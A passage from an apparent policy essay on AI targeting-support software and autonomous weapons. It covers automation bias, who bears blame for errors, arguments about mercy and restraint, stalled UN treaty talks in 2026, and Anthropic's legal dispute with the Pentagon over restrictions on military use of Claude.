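Defenders of the software also dispute it. JUSTICE (2026), a legal journal, describes an Israeli "Target Room" in which legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets, and maintains that only a commander can decide to use force. This is a good procedure, but the description doesn't show how long the team spends on each target or how often it rejects one.

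Even a sceptical officer can't spot an out-of-date entry from the software's own data, so the critics don't need to show that officers are gullible. The number of targets and the lack of independent evidence are stronger reasons than automation bias to treat decision-support software as the more urgent problem.

The law of war covers every attack, whoever or whatever proposed it, and requires attackers to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't choose a method that leaves almost no time for checking and then use the lack of time as an excuse. This argument is persuasive when the attacker controls the timing, as with a list of buildings to strike, but it doesn't work against a crew facing an incoming missile, because the enemy has determined how long they have to respond.

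A moratorium could do harm if it also stopped armies from using software to prevent mistakes, such as a program that detects a playground beside a supposed barracks. Human Rights Watch's wording may avoid this, since it covers AI "as the basis for targeting decisions". A program that only flagged problems with targets people had chosen would arguably still be allowed.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

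Armed forces haven't always worked out what they expect of the person who approves a machine's recommendation. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, discusses a commander who approves an AI-written strike in under 90 seconds. It finds that published Australian doctrine has no standard for judging that decision.

Without a standard, people can easily blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure and protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447. She argues that public accounts focused on the mistakes of operators and pilots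 and paid too little attention to how automation had shaped what they knew and could do.

Suppose an officer has 20 seconds for each name on a list, and she approves a strike on a man whom the software has confused with his brother. The record will show her name and when she approved the strike, but it may not include the decision to give her 20 seconds or the developer's choice not to display how old the phone data was.

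Ramos was in a different position in 2009. He told his commander at once that the order to fire had been his decision and responsibility. He could have refused, he knew his men, and he had several sources to weigh, so the blame he accepted matched the control he had.

Critics of autonomous weapons often describe a different problem, a "responsibility gap" in which nobody is to blame. International law partly fills this gap. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a journal on humanitarian work, explains that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts even when they involve AI. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* argues that a commander who authorises a weapon remains ultimately responsible for using it lawfully. On this view, the difficulties in holding states responsible come from weaknesses in the law of war that predate AI, such as its unclear treatment of honest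 mistakes.

That is a reasonable answer to the worry that nobody will be responsible, but it makes Elish's worry more pressing. A commander can be formally responsible for a weapon whose behaviour she had no realistic way to predict. Rosen and Anderson-Samways' proposal to name an accountable person for each engagement would help if that person could slow the campaign down or demand a new photograph, but it would create a crumple zone if the person were a junior officer at the end of the process.

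A fairer approach would assign blame according to who could have prevented the error, and when. In the case of the wrong brother, part of the blame would fall on the people who set the pace, tested the software and designed the screen. Hawley took roughly this approach when he placed most of the responsibility for the Patriot shootdowns on people above the crews.

Better machines would make such cases less common but no fairer, because operators would get less practice and so have even less real control when the system failed.

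### Does it matter that a person could have chosen otherwise?

In the law review article *Programmed to Obey* (2025), law professors Shany and Shereshevsky ask what would be wrong with an autonomous weapon that obeyed the law perfectly. A short version, *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, starts from the fact that the law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but generally doesn't oblige them to. Soldiers sometimes hold back out of compassion, on a whim or for no reason they could give. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights, saw him as a fellow human being and didn't shoot.

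A weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds turns the permission to attack into something like an order. The people it attacks cannot hope for mercy, because nobody on the attacking side can change their mind and spare them. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that this offends human dignity, which they connect with having some influence over one's own fate.

They acknowledge that engineers might one day build a weapon that sometimes holds back, which would weaken the argument, although a weapon that imitated human mercy might also imitate human cruelty. They also don't think dignity justifies an absolute ban, because if autonomous weapons saved enough lives, that could outweigh the loss of choice.

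One objection is that many ordinary weapons also leave little room for mercy. An artillery crew firing at a position 30 kilometres away can't see a soldier they might have pitied. The crew can still refuse to fire, but a commander can also refuse to activate an autonomous weapon. The two cases seem to differ only in how much time and distance separate the last human choice from the death. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search for people over a long period and weakest against those that strike a known position within seconds.

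Shany and Shereshevsky generally don't extend this argument to decision-support software, because an officer can still decline to attack, and they think even a constrained choice could be enough. That looks generous given the human-factors evidence. An officer who approves hundreds of names a day never meets the people on the list and may have neither the time nor the information that would prompt compassion, so the choice is not much like the one in Walzer's stories.

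### Lawful targets and the loss of restraint

Software can also weaken restraint by finding lawful targets faster. Shereshevsky, in an argument he developed with Shany, describes the law as a ceiling on violence. Armies usually stay below it for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find and attack everything the law lets them. Decision-support software removes much of this last limit.

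This is compatible with the view that an officer's freedom to refuse protects dignity, because officers can remain free to spare any particular target even if the total number of attacks rises steeply.

Suppose human analysts find 100 lawful targets a year. Commanders strike 80 of them, and each strike kills one civilian on average, which is legal because the military advantage is large enough. Software then finds 50 lawful targets a day, or 18,250 a year. The commanders become choosier and strike only a tenth of them, or 1,825. Civilian deaths rise from 80 to 1,825 a year, although every target was lawful, the software made no mistakes and nobody overtrusted it.

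The law doesn't prevent this, because it weighs the civilian harm from each attack against that attack's advantage. Shereshevsky discusses two possible changes for strikes that rely on such software. One would presume a strike illegal if the expected harm to civilians exceeded a fixed threshold. The other would allow a strike to harm civilians only if its target were high-value. He acknowledges that states would struggle to define "high-value", and that the rules might encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

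A threshold would do nothing in the example unless it were extremely low, because no single strike kills many people. Restricting such strikes to high-value targets would work better because it would reduce their number. Limiting the total number of strikes would address the problem most directly, but it's hard to imagine an army at war accepting such a limit.

The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says, and has gaps. A longer list lets a commander pick the targets that endanger the fewest civilians. If the 1,825 strikes killed one civilian for every five strikes, 365 civilians would die, which is still more than four times the original number but far below 1,825. Faster strikes might also end a war sooner. Shereshevsky leaves open whether a state intent on destruction would do much less damage without the software. Still, the law of stretched systems gives some reason to expect armies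 to use most of the capacity they gain.

The table sets out which objections to delegating lethal decisions would survive better machines.

| Objection | Effect of much more reliable machines | Does it apply to decision-support software? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines pick the wrong targets | Weakens it, if they are also reliable in combat | Yes |
| People don't catch the machines' mistakes | Weakens it partly, since there are fewer mistakes but people catch a smaller share | Yes |
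| The nearest person takes the blame | Makes such cases rarer, but no fairer | Yes |
| Nobody can choose to show mercy | Little or none | Less, because an officer can still refuse |
| Armies attack far more lawful targets | None, or strengthens it | Yes |

So a general who proves that a new weapon is safer than a platoon has answered the first objection and part of the second. Someone who opposes the weapon on grounds of dignity or restraint could accept all the test results and still oppose it.

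### International rules on overtrust

More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding declaration the United States launched in 2023. Under one clause, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Unlike Directive 3000.09, the declaration also covers decision-support systems.

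A UN expert group that meets in Geneva has used similar wording in its draft text on autonomous weapons, which calls for measures to reduce automation bias among operators.

It is encouraging that diplomats have adopted a term from human-factors research. But the declaration's clause relies on training, and the evidence that training reduces automation bias is mixed. The clause doesn't require that reviewers have enough time to review a target or evidence from outside the machine, or that anyone measure how many mistakes they catch. A state could comply by giving its officers a one-hour lecture. Human Rights Watch has similarly criticized several recent declarations as too abstract.

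The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a Peruvian ambassador proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. The plan gave states 15 days of talks in each of the next two years to complete a draft (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Most states at the conference initially supported it.

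*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night. Løvold supports a treaty and presents the outcome as a defeat. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text that would have had them "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

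The conference therefore gave the expert group two more years but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States will wait until after the drafting to decide whether the result should be binding. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

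Even a strong treaty from these talks would probably not cover decision-support software, because the talks are about autonomous weapons. If officers at Minab or in Gaza approved the attacks themselves, most of the rules states have debated in Geneva wouldn't have applied.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The American AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over some of the same questions. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

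In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not exercise the judgement that professional troops do. He didn't oppose them in principle; he thought they might prove critical to national defence and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

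The Pentagon's main reason was about who should decide. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche argued that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) adds that armed forces face uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

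Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and lacked an adequate basis for the designation under one of the laws. The government had first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door, but later backed away from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could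 neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's position (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

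At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed that AI is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had cited much the same unpredictability to argue for its restriction. If unpredictability is a good reason to keep a model out of ordinary military software, it is a stronger reason to keep one out of a weapon that fires without human approval.

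Who should decide is still an open question. Thayer has a point that a general can't plan around a supplier's changing views, and Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. But an engineer who knows how a product fails has information the buyer needs, and a buyer who punishes warnings may hear fewer of them.

Anthropic's restriction had the same gap as the directive, because it covered weapons that select and attack targets on their own but not software that recommends targets to a person. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces used Claude with Maven in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

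Neither court decided whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.
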